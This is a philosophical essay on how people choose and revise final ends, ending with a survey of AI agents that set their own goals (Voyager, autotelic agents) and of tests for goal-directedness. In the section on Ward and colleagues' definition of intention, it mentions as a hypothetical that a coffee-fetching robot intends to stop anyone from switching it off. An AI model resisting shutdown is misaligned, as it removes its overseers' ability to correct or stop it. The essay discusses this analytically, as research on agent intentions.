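People sometimes give up too much to keep options open. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had 157 people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Each player had 100 clicks. A click inside a room earned 3 cents on average, and a click on a different door earned nothing. In half the conditions, the doors stayed available throughout. In the other half, a door shrank with every click the player made elsewhere and vanished for good after 15 clicks, unless she clicked on it in time to restore it.

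Players changed rooms 7.47 times on average when the doors were permanent and 16.70 times when they could vanish. All three rooms paid the same on average, so the most profitable strategy was to pick one and stay there. Compared with that strategy, players lost 8 per cent of their profits with permanent doors and 14 per cent with doors that could vanish.

The players didn't know that the rooms were equally good, so some of this switching was sensible exploration. In a second experiment, Shin and Ariely therefore told some players that the averages were the same, and let others practise first. Players in both groups still switched more when the doors could vanish. In a third experiment, charging 3 cents for each switch didn't remove the effect either.

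In a fourth experiment, some players could bring back a vanished door at no charge. They had no need to keep any door open, but they changed rooms 10.38 times on average, against 6.06 for players with permanent doors. Shin and Ariely conclude that the players disliked losing a door more than they valued the flexibility it gave them. Only cents were at stake, and people may take more care over their careers. But Kate would make the same mistake if she kept up her bookkeeping after settling on surgery just because she hated to give it up.

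## Choosing, revising and dropping final ends

Kate has to settle on surgery before she can drop her bookkeeping, and it is not obvious how she could reason her way to that choice. Reasoning about means starts from an end, and she has no career goal yet. Schmidtz answers that she can start from the end of settling on a career. He calls such ends "maieutic", from the Greek word for midwifery, because Socrates is supposed to have taught by helping students give birth to knowledge they already half had.

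Kate uses ordinary means to search for a career. To choose well, she needs to know what surgeons do all day, which requires spending time in a hospital, so she calls one. The search differs from specification in what counts as success. Someone who wants exercise and decides on a two-mile run still has to run to achieve that end. Kate achieves her end of settling on a career as soon as she decides to become a surgeon, even though she is years away from being one.

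### Choosing an end and pursuing it

Schmidtz argues that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it, so surgery can be a final end for Kate even if she chose it in order to have a career. If she wanted to be a surgeon purely for the prestige, she would have no reason left to be one once she stopped caring about prestige. But the end of settling on a career disappears as soon as she achieves it, while her reasons for practising surgery remain. She may still value having a career without needing to pursue one, just as Schmidtz values his car but has no need to pursue it unless its brake fails on a hill.

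His own love of writing helped him get a job at a research university, and when he began to cultivate it he may have known that good things happen to people who love to write. But he doubts that retiring will end his desire to write. Similarly, if Kate had loved her husband only as a way of having someone to love, then after his death she could go back to looking for a husband as if she had never had one. People who lose someone they love can't do this, which suggests that devotion can become more than a means to the purpose it first served.

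Kate still has to choose between surgery and accountancy, and the goal of settling on a career gives her no reason to prefer either. Schmidtz bases the choice on a wider end, finding something to live for, which people can achieve to a greater or lesser degree. An end gives someone more to live for if she feels that it matters, if she can become good at it, if it is hard enough to absorb her, and if other people depend on her doing it. Kate also likes playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her the sense of competence that surgery can. Someone might get more to live for from coaching children's football than from a frustrating attempt to end world hunger, even though ending hunger is more important.

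These rules of thumb may leave several careers tied. Schmidtz thinks Kate should then pick one and hope to grow into it, much as someone who needs a car eventually has to buy one even if no model is clearly best. He also recognizes that growing into a choice can hide a mistake. A chess grandmaster may find chess supremely important partly because he is losing the capacity to find anything else important. Though perfectly satisfied, he may have less to live for than he could have had.

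### What is left of instrumentalism

Kate has reasoned only about means, yet she has ended up with a final end. Schmidtz presents this as a way to keep instrumentalist reasoning while rejecting the claim that ends lie outside it. He does not think it is enough to deliberate about the parts of an end, as Wiggins's Aristotle does, because a person can deliberate about whether to run two miles without asking whether she should exercise at all.

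An instrumentalist will want to know what justifies the end of finding something to live for. One could take that end as given, or point out that people with something to live for are more likely to survive, and take survival as given. Schmidtz prefers a circular justification. People begin with an instinct to survive, which drives them to find things to live for. Once they have found some, they have a reason to survive beyond instinct, because they need to stay alive to pursue them. Each end in the circle then has a rationale. He compares the original instinct to a launching pad, because its purpose is to start a process that leaves it behind.

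Kate's case is a good counterexample to Russell's claim that reason has nothing to do with the choice of ends. It is a weaker objection to Hume, who could say that a passion started the process and that Kate then used reason to find out what would satisfy her, a role he always allowed it. Schmidtz claims only that final ends can be rational as choices, not that the ends themselves can be rational. So Kate may have an excellent reason to acquire some demanding end even if she cannot determine by reason whether surgery is worth doing. The circle does not help, because a gangster could complete it too. His feuds give him something to live for, and he has to stay alive to carry them on.

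### The use of having final ends

Frankfurt's 1992 essay *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (Frankfurt, 2009) begins with the familiar idea that a means gets its value from an end outside it. He argues that final ends are also useful, because they give people something worthwhile to do. Without them, he says, people would be bored in a way that empties their lives of meaning.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, imagines someone who wants each thing only for the sake of something else. This person would be busy but would never feel that he had achieved anything. A final end is not enough by itself, though. Schmidtz quotes Frankfurt's example of a person who could do a great deal of good by pressing a button. If pressing it was the only meaningful thing she ever did, her life would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that took complex and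 varied work.

This gives a person reason to want ends that will use what she has. MacIver (2025) describes having a stock of anecdotes that feel as if they ought to be for something, and calls them means without an end. Someone with many such stories might decide to write a memoir to put them to use. She would be reasoning from means to an end, the reverse of what the cook does.

Frankfurt's argument resembles Nguyen's account of players who take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. But players can adopt that goal when a game starts and drop it when the game ends, whereas Frankfurt thinks that final ends come from love, and that nobody can love something just by deciding to. At most, people can arrange their lives to make love more likely. If he is right, the usefulness of final ends gives Kate a reason to spend a week in the hospital and see whether she comes to love the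 work. That usefulness can't make her care about surgery, and it gives her just as much reason to try any other end that would keep her as fully occupied.

### Goals that people expect to drop

In her thesis *Are Our Goals Really What We're After?* (2012), Margaret Bowman argues that people use long-term goals mainly to set priorities in the present, and that achieving the goals is not the point of having them. Most people abandon most of their long-term goals, but on this view that need not be a failure. For example, at twenty, Kate studies anatomy instead of going to a party because she intends to become a surgeon. If she gives up surgery at twenty-five, she will still have used the goal to organise five years of her life.

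A goal she expects to drop can still guide her planning, though her doubts change her priorities. Suppose her training takes ten years, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance that she will lose interest. The chance that she will still want to be a surgeon at the end is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An exercise that is useful only to surgeons is then about a third as valuable as it would be if she were certain to continue. Studying anatomy loses less of its value, because she could also use it as a nurse or an illustrator.

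But suppose she is sure that she will give up surgery in five years. Then the steps that would pay off only in the tenth year are pointless, and she should take the others for whatever they give her before she stops, not because they lead to surgery. Millgram (2023), in *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency*, describes Bowman's view in terms of "aspirations", which self-aware people expect to abandon long before they achieve them. He imagines teaching someone a version of chess in which she aspires to checkmate the king but can expect to give that up during the game for another aspiration, which she will also give up. He doubts anyone would want to play.

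Bowman can avoid this difficulty if people know only that they drop most of their goals, and not which ones, just as people marry knowing the divorce rate. Her view is less plausible for someone who can already predict which goal they will drop and roughly when. Even then, the goal might help if that person could forget the prediction while working, as a player of Twister tries hard not to fall.

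Frankfurt's account fits less well with an end that a person expects to lose. He holds that a person who cares about something wants to go on wanting it, at least until she reaches the goal, and takes steps to refresh the desire if it fades. Someone who cared about surgery in this way could predict that she would give it up, but she would treat the prediction as a warning. Bowman's more relaxed attitude seems right for someone who has discovered that she prefers teaching, but too generous to someone who gave up because the exams were hard and now wishes she hadn't.

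### Dewey's targets

The American pragmatist John Dewey had already suggested that goals exist for the sake of present activity. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he argues that people set up targets to make their shooting more effective and more interesting, rather than starting to shoot because there were targets. He calls such a goal an end-in-view, meaning a result that someone foresees while acting and uses to direct what she does next. When she reaches it, or when it stops being helpful, she sets up another.

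Dewey also denies that anyone can judge an end apart from its means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he borrows a comic story by Charles Lamb about people who first taste roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down houses whenever they want pork. Their mistake lies in valuing the result without considering what it takes to get it, not in liking pork.

A Humean can explain this as a conflict between two ends, since the villagers presumably want houses as well. But Dewey's point describes open-ended goals better than a contest between fixed desires does. When the writer began her book about her village, she did not know that it would mean asking an old man about a boat he cannot bear to mention. What she learns about the means changes which book she wants to write, and she was right not to settle that beforehand.

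### Learning what matters

Millgram makes a stronger claim than Dewey's example of the villagers requires. He argues that people learn from experience what is worth wanting in the first place, through reasoning he calls practical induction. Buckareff gives an example in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, his review of the book that sets out the idea. He has drunk many pints of Guinness and each was worth drinking, so he concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. The premises are judgments about what was worth doing on particular occasions, and the conclusion is a more general judgment of the same kind.

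A sceptic can describe this as ordinary means-end reasoning. The drinker predicts from past pints that he will enjoy the next one, he already wants a beer he will enjoy, and he orders a Guinness as a means to that. Millgram accepts that this is sometimes what happens. But he argues that this account works only if the person already has a desire that matches the prediction, and people entering a new field often don't. Someone who has never worked with clay, for example, has no desires about clay that her discoveries could help her satisfy. Buckareff is not certain that this answers the sceptic, who might say that people always have a general desire for enjoyment.

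Millgram (2006), in *Serial Hyperspecializers, and How They Think*, a draft paper, offers a reply to that too. He thinks of pleasure as a signal rather than a goal. Roughly, pleasure indicates that things are getting better and displeasure that they are getting worse, which is why pleasure fades once things stop improving. Success makes people more ambitious, and disappointment makes them lower their aims. A photographer may notice that she is awkward with her models and miserable at work, but that time passes quickly when she animates clay figures and that she keeps improving. She concludes that she should give her time to clay. Pleasure helped her decide, but she need not have wanted it for its own sake.

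Interest and boredom similarly guide attention. An explorer can't use the goal of exploring to decide whether to go left or right, but she may find the left-hand path more interesting. If her sense of what is interesting has served her well in other valleys, she has some reason to follow it.

Signals such as a feeling of failure can help a person revise her goals only if they can conflict with the goals she already has. Someone who gets everything she wants and still feels that she is failing has learned something about her wants. But these signals can malfunction, and training affects them, so she can't treat them as infallible.

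### Plans that come apart

A person can discover new ends when her plans go wrong. Most practical reasoning is defeasible, meaning that a good argument for doing something can fail when the person learns something new, even if everything she already believed was true. Millgram had good reasons to take a trip abroad, but they would not have justified going if he had known that he would spend the trip in quarantine, that his pet had an urgent problem, or that the airline's planes were crashing. Nobody can list all such defeaters in advance.

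In Millgram's view, a defeater can matter to someone independently of any goal she is already pursuing. Suppose the writer is about to leave for an interview when she hears that the old fisherman is ill and alone. She goes to look after him and leaves her recorder at home. Later she realises that keeping the last few crews company has become one of her reasons for going to the village, whether or not she ever finishes the book. Millgram would say that she has acquired a final end by noticing that something defeated her plan. An instrumentalist can answer that she must have cared about the man already, or his illness would not have stopped her. This is hard to rule out, but it is very easy to say afterwards, and nobody could have predicted her response from what she had wanted before.

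Games leave out most of this, which is why Millgram thinks they are a misleading guide to how people act. Chess lessons usually begin with the objective, which is not negotiable. A player can't propose halfway through that making the king a lame duck should be enough, and someone who arranges her pawns in a pretty pattern for its own sake is no longer really playing. Only considerations that bear on winning can defeat a move. Danger to her queen counts, but the ugliness of castles as relics of feudalism does not. A player may discover during a game that she needs to control the centre of the board, but not that checkmate doesn't matter.

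Millgram suspects that this is partly why people enjoy games. Deliberating about ends is frustrating and hard to score, so designers leave it out. Philosophers who study decisions through games will therefore see too little of it. As a large exception, he allows that friends who talk over last night's game and decide what to play next are deliberating about ends, even though nobody does so while playing. People who invent games also deliberate about ends, often without much idea of what they are aiming for.

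He also thinks philosophers should take seriously the possibility that some activity has no goals and is guided by feedback. An explorer who turns towards whatever interests her and away from whatever bores her may be acting in this way. She responds to what she finds and doesn't look for means of staying interested, which counts against saying that staying interested is her goal. But responding to feedback may not be reasoning. Frankfurt points out that an insect dodges a hand intelligently, adjusting to each new swipe, without deliberating. The explorer does more than the insect if she notices a pattern in her responses, for example that ridges disappoint her and streams do not, and plans tomorrow's route accordingly.

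### People who change specialisms

Millgram explains why creatures might need to revise their ends by comparing three ways of fitting into the world. A migrating bird has a fixed set of urges that suit the places it visits. An imaginary creature he calls Piltdown Man can be a fisherman, a merchant or a yak herder, but each individual acquires one way of life when young and keeps it for life. Instrumentalism, he argues, is a good theory of rationality for Piltdown Man. Humans, whom Millgram calls serial hyperspecializers, can acquire several ways of life in turn, including ones that did not exist when they were born, and each comes with its own goals and standards. When slide rules disappeared, for example, the people who made them had to learn to do something else or be stuck with an obsolete specialty.

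A person can also have several specialisms at once. Millgram describes a woman who divides her time between medical journalism, avant-garde installations and a house in a small town. She can use the standards of journalism to judge which client is more prestigious, and those of the art world to judge which exhibition is, but she cannot use either to decide whether to write another article or weed the garden. Millgram thinks this is how things normally look to someone who is doing well, although on a theory that requires a common scale it is a defect in her values. He thinks she can shift her time according to which activity is going better.

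He does not claim that everyone should live like this. Older people find it harder to learn new skills, and in a poor or war-torn society there may be few specialisms to move between. He also concedes that an arrangement can be useful without being rational. For example, people who overrate their looks and driving may be happier for it even though they are mistaken.

### Values one cannot yet see

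Millgram's signals are least helpful to someone at the start of something difficult. Someone who wants to appreciate classical music but falls asleep at concerts is getting a clear signal to stop. Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people like her, who try to acquire a value they do not yet fully grasp. The aspiring listener can't give a music lover's reason for going to a concert, because she can't yet hear what the music lover hears. But if she went only to impress her friends, she would not be trying to love music. Callard thinks her reasons combine something that appeals to her now, such as the chocolate she promises herself for staying awake, with the value she hopes to appreciate later and knows she barely understands yet.

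In Chicago Booth Review's *Where Do Goals Come From?* (2020), a public conversation, Callard describes how her desires developed. She now enjoys speaking to an audience, but she used to be afraid of it. Her school happened to have a debating team, and she liked debating although she mostly lost. Someone judging by her competence would have told her to try another hobby, while someone judging by her enjoyment would have told her to stay.

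The psychologist Ayelet Fishbach, the other speaker, reports a study that may explain why aspirants need the chocolate. She and her colleagues asked students entering a university library how enjoyable and how important their work was, and asked them to send a text when they finished. Only enjoyment predicted how long they stayed. This is a correlation over a single visit, so it doesn't show what keeps people going for years, but it suggests that believing music is important won't keep someone in her seat for long.

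Unlike the teenage Kate, the aspiring listener already has a particular end, but she doesn't know what makes it worth having and has to pursue it to find out. This is a serious problem for planning, because she can't tell which means are promising. She usually has to rely on a teacher's judgment until she develops her own.

### By what standard?

Anyone who claims to have chosen a final end well seems to need a standard for judging it, and then another standard for judging that one. Frankfurt argues in the same way that a thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so nobody can establish that something is important without already knowing how to tell which differences are important. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* raises a similar regress against Frankfurt's own account of how people evaluate themselves. If a person assesses her desires by asking which ones she wants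 to have, we can ask why those further wants should have any authority.

Frankfurt argues that the regress stops at what a person already cares about. She has to find this out before she can ask what she should care about, and she cannot help caring about some of it. If she tried to suspend all her commitments and choose from a neutral position, she could not begin. This seems right about where deliberation starts but is less convincing about where justification ends, since people sometimes cannot help caring about things that ruin them. Someone who believes in objective value can also resist Frankfurt's argument about importance. A drug that stops agony makes an important difference, and it is not clear that anyone needs a further standard to see this.

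Millgram compares choosing standards to choosing a currency. A government that replaces gold coins with paper money can't justify the change by showing that it will have more gold coins or more paper money. If every such decision needed a further currency for counting the costs and benefits, the decisions would never end. Millgram stops the regress with signals of success and failure, which do not presuppose the new standards. But a person still has to decide when to trust those signals, as the sleeping concertgoer shows. Dewey would judge an end-in-view by whether it resolves the difficulty that prompted it, which works well when the difficulty is clear. But Kate's difficulty is that she has nothing to aim at, and many careers would resolve that.

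Schmidtz and Richardson let ends support one another, so that no single end has to support the rest. Schmidtz agrees with Frankfurt that people need a fairly stable set of concerns to begin with, but adds that they can replace those concerns later, as people outgrow the concerns of childhood. Callard argues that the standard for an aspirant's efforts comes from the values she will have if she succeeds, not from the values she has now. This explains why a beginning music student can be right to distrust her own boredom. But the same reasoning is open to a cult recruit, who may expect to see the value of obedience once she has practised it for long enough, and may well be right about how she will feel. To distinguish the two, Callard has to say that music really is valuable and obedience to the leader is not, which neither woman can verify at the start.

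Nobody in this dispute has a standard for assessing ends that applies to every end and needs no support itself. This is a limited problem, because people rarely have to assess all their ends at once. The writer can judge her book in light of her friendships today and wait until next year to judge those friendships in light of something else.

### Are such reasons optional?

Candace Vogler would ask why anyone has to attend to these considerations. Millgram regards her book *Reasonably Vicious* (2002) as the best case for the view he opposes, which is that actions must be directed toward objectives and that any reason not generated by an objective is optional. Vogler argues that whatever a person does intentionally, she does in steps that lead to an end or form part of one, so she can't act without being answerable to reasons about means, though she can act without caring whether an action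 is kind, fitting or pleasant. Anscombe's man at the pump knows that he is pumping poisoned water, and he has an answer to nearly every "why?". He is wicked, but Vogler holds that his wickedness need not involve any failure of reason.

Mylonaki (2018) places Vogler among philosophers who derive the norms of means-end reasoning from the nature of intentional action, understood as a finite process that reaches a completing stage if all goes well. Mylonaki rejects this approach and sketches an alternative based on Iris Murdoch. The approach Mylonaki rejects fits baking a cake better than exploring, which has no completing stage. Vogler could answer that each walk up a ridge has one, and that the walks are parts of the exploration. But the explorer chooses one ridge over another mostly because it looks interesting, and this answer would make such reasons optional even though the explorer has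 almost no others.

Another example is a surgeon who passed every exam, got the post she wanted, and now dreads going to work. On Millgram's view, her dread is evidence that she was wrong about what matters to her, and she reasons badly if she ignores it. Vogler can allow that the dread gives the surgeon a reason to leave if she chooses to treat it as one, and would deny only that carrying on regardless is a mistake in reasoning.

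## Artificial agents that set their own goals

Programmers have built software agents that choose their own goals, starting with little more than a sentence describing a broad aim. The surgeon who dreads going to work, by contrast, has years of experience to draw on when she reasons about what she wants.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe an early example, Voyager, a program that played the video game Minecraft. Players dig up materials and combine them into tools, and the game doesn't set a goal for them. Voyager relied on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 that its ultimate goal was to "discover as many diverse things as possible". A player can't work backward from that goal, because she can't list what she has yet to discover. Voyager got from the goal to an action by repeating five steps.

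1. Propose a task. GPT-4 received the aim, a description of the player's surroundings and possessions, and lists of the tasks that had succeeded and failed so far. It also had instructions to avoid anything too hard. In a desert, for example, collecting cactus would be a better choice than mining iron.
2. Look for help. The program searched a library of its earlier solutions for the five most relevant to the task.
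3. Write and run code. GPT-4 wrote a short program to carry out the task, then revised it in response to error messages and reports from the game.
4. Judge success. Another copy of GPT-4 decided whether the player had completed the task and, if not, suggested what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager went on to a different task.
5. Store the solution. If the task succeeded, its code went into the library.

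Once the task was to make a stone shovel, backward chaining was possible. The shovel needs sticks, sticks need planks, and planks need a log. But no such chain led from the goal of discovering diverse things to the shovel, which was just something new that the agent could make.

Voyager found 63 kinds of item in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents that Wang and colleagues tested. When they replaced its task proposer with a random list of tasks, the number fell by 93 per cent. They suggest that some tasks were too hard when attempted out of order. A hand-designed list also did worse than GPT-4's proposals, partly because it took no account of the player's situation. Removing the copy of GPT-4 that judged success cut the number of items by 73 per cent. Without it, Voyager had no good way to tell when to retry a task and when to move on.

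Two of the rival agents, ReAct and Reflexion, had no task proposer and made hardly any progress. Another, AutoGPT, divided the broad aim into subgoals and took 92 rounds on average to make a wooden tool, compared with 6 for Voyager. The more likely explanations for this difference are Voyager's task proposer and separate judge, both of which AutoGPT lacked. The library can't explain it, since Voyager needed only 7 rounds without it. Wang and colleagues adapted all three rivals from other kinds of work, so the comparison may exaggerate Voyager's advantage.

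The library was more useful when the researchers put the player in a new world and gave it a definite goal, such as making a compass or a golden sword, which GPT-4 could break into subgoals. Voyager completed all four such tasks on every attempt, in about 18 to 21 rounds, compared with 26 to 36 without the library. It had acquired these skills before anyone specified what they would be used for, much as Kate learns to drive before choosing a career.

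Both the proposer and the judge made mistakes. GPT-4 sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, and the judge once failed to accept spider string as evidence that the player had beaten a spider. The aim was also less open than it sounds. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later project that builds on Voyager, the prompt for proposing tasks focused on collecting the game's resources, from wood to diamond. So the researchers had already partly specified "diverse things", and their main measure of discovery was a count of items, which would not include finding a beautiful valley with nothing new to pick up.

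### Goals with a built-in test

Reinforcement learning researchers built agents that chose their own goals before language models could do this. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) uses the existing term "autotelic" for such agents and contrasts them with agents that receive a bonus for individual actions, as curiosity-driven programs do in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

A typical autotelic agent might control a simulated robot arm. It picks a position for a block, tries to put the block there, and rewards itself if the block ends up close enough. To avoid wasting practice, it can favour goals on which it is improving. Suppose its success rate has recently risen from 10 to 30 per cent for pushing the block, risen from 95 to 96 per cent for touching it, and stayed at 0 for stacking it. It should practise pushing, because it has almost mastered touching and is not improving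 at stacking.

This agent doesn't need a second program to judge success, because its designers have given it a set of possible goals and a way to measure the distance to each. But it can't choose a goal outside that set, whereas GPT-4 could propose any goal it could put into words, including making a sword that nobody could make.

Another branch of AI, called goal reasoning, studies agents that adopt, change and drop goals while carrying out a plan. *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems* (Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues, 2022) describes how current systems do this. The agent watches for differences between what it expected and what it observes, forms a hypothesis about the cause, and adopts a goal to deal with it. For example, a robot delivering a parcel might find smoke in the corridor, infer that something is on fire, and drop the delivery to raise the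 alarm.

Cardona-Rivera and colleagues call a problem "closed" if the agent keeps one goal throughout, as the cook does on her trip for eggs, and "open" if the agent must also reason about which goal to pursue. Their example of an open problem is an adventure game in which every action has a predictable result and the player can see everything relevant, but she keeps taking on new quests. A standard planner could solve any one of these quests but has no systematic way to go from one goal to another.

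Researchers have not settled whether this differs from ordinary planning. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues point out that a planner already generates goals whenever an action has an unmet precondition, and must choose which to pursue first. They also report an argument by Paredes and Ruml that goal reasoning is just planning at several levels of abstraction. This is plausible for the delivery robot if its designers also gave it the standing aim of keeping people safe, because raising the alarm would then be a means to that aim. But if the designers only wrote a rule that smoke triggers an alarm, the new goal serves no wider aim of the robot's. Someone who saw the robot respond to a single fire couldn't tell whether it had the wider aim.

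### An agent with nothing in particular to do

Nachkov and colleagues gave an agent even less direction than Voyager had. It used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and could list, read and write files in a folder. If the user didn't set a task, the agent had to propose one, solve it and save a summary in a memory file for its next run. The researchers also instructed it in its prompt to be curious.

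The agent was good at solving the tasks it proposed but much worse at proposing them. Over several unsupervised runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, and several programs for recognising square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in the data used to train language models, and that this model had probably never been trained to come up with tasks. The agent looked at its files only when the prompt encouraged it to explore them, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones repeatedly.

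Gaps in the agent's memory caused some of the repetition. It sometimes didn't record that it had completed a task, or saved the result without the task itself, and then proposed the same task again. The tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to save the task, what it had done and the outcome together. If a user asked for something more novel, the next task changed accordingly, but the agent didn't save the request, so the effect soon wore off.

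It also followed long, concrete instructions reliably but failed on deliberately ambiguous tasks, sometimes because it gave up early or didn't look around enough. This fits the view that an agent can be excellent at finding means and poor at making a vague end specific. However, the evidence consists of observations of one small model, with no success rates or comparison with larger ones. Nachkov and colleagues think training could teach language models to choose worthwhile tasks, just as it has taught them to solve problems.

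### Goals that people invent

People easily set their own goals. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, mention a man who set himself the challenge of parking in every space in a supermarket car park. To study this, they put people in a virtual child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game that could be scored. They collected 98 games and translated each into a program that takes a record of what the player did and returns a score.

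The games reflected common sense about objects. People threw balls and stacked blocks, a few threw blocks, and nobody tried to stack balls. People also reused familiar parts. Davidson and colleagues broke the programs down into 126 kinds of structure, and the five most common made up almost half of all occurrences. But 63 appeared only once, which suggests that people also added ideas of their own.

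Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games. It learned to score human games above versions with randomly altered parts, and it used this score to guide a search through new combinations of parts. The search kept many different kinds of game so that it wouldn't produce only variations on one. Human judges couldn't distinguish the model's games from people's when both were of the same general kind. On average, they gave lower ratings to the model's games when no participant had invented a game of that kind. Some of these games combined sensible parts that didn't belong together, such as throwing golf balls and arranging blocks.

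The model's score also predicted how much fun people thought a game would be, although the model had no aim of having fun. It could therefore produce a goal that a person would like to pursue, but it had no further end of its own for that goal to serve. The participants, by contrast, could presumably have said why they liked their games.

They also had to invent goals with a score, so their games can't show how often people choose goals that are hard to check. *Novel Goal Creation and Evaluation in Open-Ended Games*, by Todd, Chu and colleagues, provides some evidence on this from Minecraft. The researchers asked 50 people for goals that were achievable within a few minutes and objectively measurable. They then tried to write a sample of 150 goals as programs, each with a definite test. This worked for 100 of them, including "jump from a mountain into a body of water", but not for "build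 a house", because Minecraft doesn't define a house.

Recent players proposed more building goals, while novices proposed more goals of crafting items from fixed recipes. Voyager was more like a novice, since it mostly worked on tasks whose success it could check in the player's inventory. It did build a house in one demonstration, but the version of GPT-4 it used couldn't take images as input, so people had to look at the building and say what was wrong, or divide the work into steps.

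### Working out a goal that someone else has set

An agent can also face a goal that is definite but hidden. In ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, an agent enters unfamiliar game-like environments and must work out the goal of each. People can solve all of them, but leading AI models at the time of release scored under 1 per cent.

Doing well on this test would show that a language model could act on a goal nobody had spelled out for it. But every environment already has a right answer, so the agent discovers an end rather than forming one. A model could solve every environment and still propose another calculator when given a folder of files and no task.

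### Changing the aim

When an agent has only a broad aim, that aim might determine which tasks the agent picks and when it drops them. Or the aim might only prompt the model to list things that people usually do in Minecraft, in which case it would not anchor anything.

One way to test whether an agent's aim influences the tasks it sets itself is to change the aim and nothing else. If the agent proposes the same tasks whether its aim is to discover diverse things, to live as long as possible or to build a beautiful town, the aim makes no difference. The comparison should focus on later tasks, since nearly every Minecraft player begins by collecting wood, whatever their aim. Wang and colleagues removed or replaced six parts of Voyager, and the 93 per cent drop shows how much the choice of tasks mattered. But they did not test a different aim with the same task proposer, so the drop does not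 show how much the aim influenced that choice.

Rewording the aim without changing its meaning also helps. "Find as great a variety of things as you can" should lead to much the same tasks as Voyager's original instruction. The agent in Nachkov and colleagues' study was very sensitive to its prompt, but it may have been responding either to what the prompt asked for or only to its phrasing.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a more exact test of intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If her car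 were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start it, so he does not intend to destroy her car.

The definition covers instrumental ends as well. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it could skip that step if the beans were sure to arrive by themselves. It also intends to stop anyone from switching it off before it has fetched the coffee.

Suppose an agent with Voyager's aim is about to mine iron for the first time but could chop wood instead. Researchers put an item the agent has never seen in a chest beside the trees and tell the agent it is there. If the agent is mining iron only to discover something new, chopping wood should now be just as good. If it is working through a list that includes "mine iron", the chest should make no difference.

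The agent may have several reasons, since iron is also useful for making tools. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, and wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. In such cases the test is to guarantee the whole set of outcomes, provided no smaller set would do. So the researchers would have to put some iron in the chest too.

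They can apply the test by watching how the agent adapts, as Ward and colleagues do with reinforcement learners and language models. But this test is equivalent to the definition based on the agent's own beliefs and utilities only if the agent behaves optimally across the relevant changes. GPT-4 didn't always behave optimally. It often tried to use cobblestones as fuel, which doesn't work in Minecraft. If it kept mining iron after hearing about the chest, it might have failed to see that the chest was relevant to its aim.

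The definition also fits some open-ended goals better than others. It works for each new discovery, even though the agent can never complete the larger aim. But if an agent explores for the sake of exploring, no other action can guarantee that it explores unless that action is itself a way of exploring. The definition depends on separating an action from its result, and an activity pursued for its own sake may not have a separate result.

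### Looking inside the model

Behaviour can mislead observers because an agent may act on false beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues therefore combined behavioural tests with probes, which are small programs meant to read information from a model's internal activity. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids with walls to a visible goal in as few steps as possible, and compared its moves with the best available ones.

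The model did worse on larger grids with more obstacles. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the layout rather than to superficial features. When the model needed a key to open a door on its route, it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still tended to move towards the key, although it reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of trials.

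This is close to the test that Ward and colleagues propose. With no door in the way, the agent doesn't need the key to get past, so an agent that sought the key only to open a door should ignore it. The model tended to go to the key anyway, which suggests that opening a door was not its only reason. It may have learned that keys in such games are usually worth having.

The probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. Many moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on this map, so the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. More moves fit the map when Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal. Some of that increase may be automatic, because considering more positions makes any move more likely to count as correct.

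Their study had a single definite destination. To look for a broad aim in the same way, researchers would need to know how a model represents an aim such as "discover diverse things", and to distinguish an aim that guides the model's choices from one it represents only because the words are in its prompt.

### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure. They criticise, among others, a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which says that an agent is directed toward a goal to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising for that goal predicts its behaviour well. On this definition, a mouse in a grid that keeps moving toward cheese has the goal of reaching it. But if the grid contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, and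 wandering at random looks the same as searching in vain.

Rajcic and Søgaard also raise a problem about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Each description fits the same behaviour in many situations, and no list of experiments could rule out every alternative. The calculations also quickly become impractical with two mice that each have to guess what the other will do. They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

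This is a good reason for researchers who report an agent's goal-directedness as a single number to say which goals and situations they considered. It doesn't show that all descriptions are equally good. If someone replaces the cheese with bread and the mouse ignores it, despite recognising it as food, then the mouse isn't just trying to avoid hunger. The test rules out some descriptions, though many will remain. Similarly, if an agent chose the same tasks whatever its aim, that would be evidence that the aim wasn't guiding it, even if researchers could never say exactly what was.

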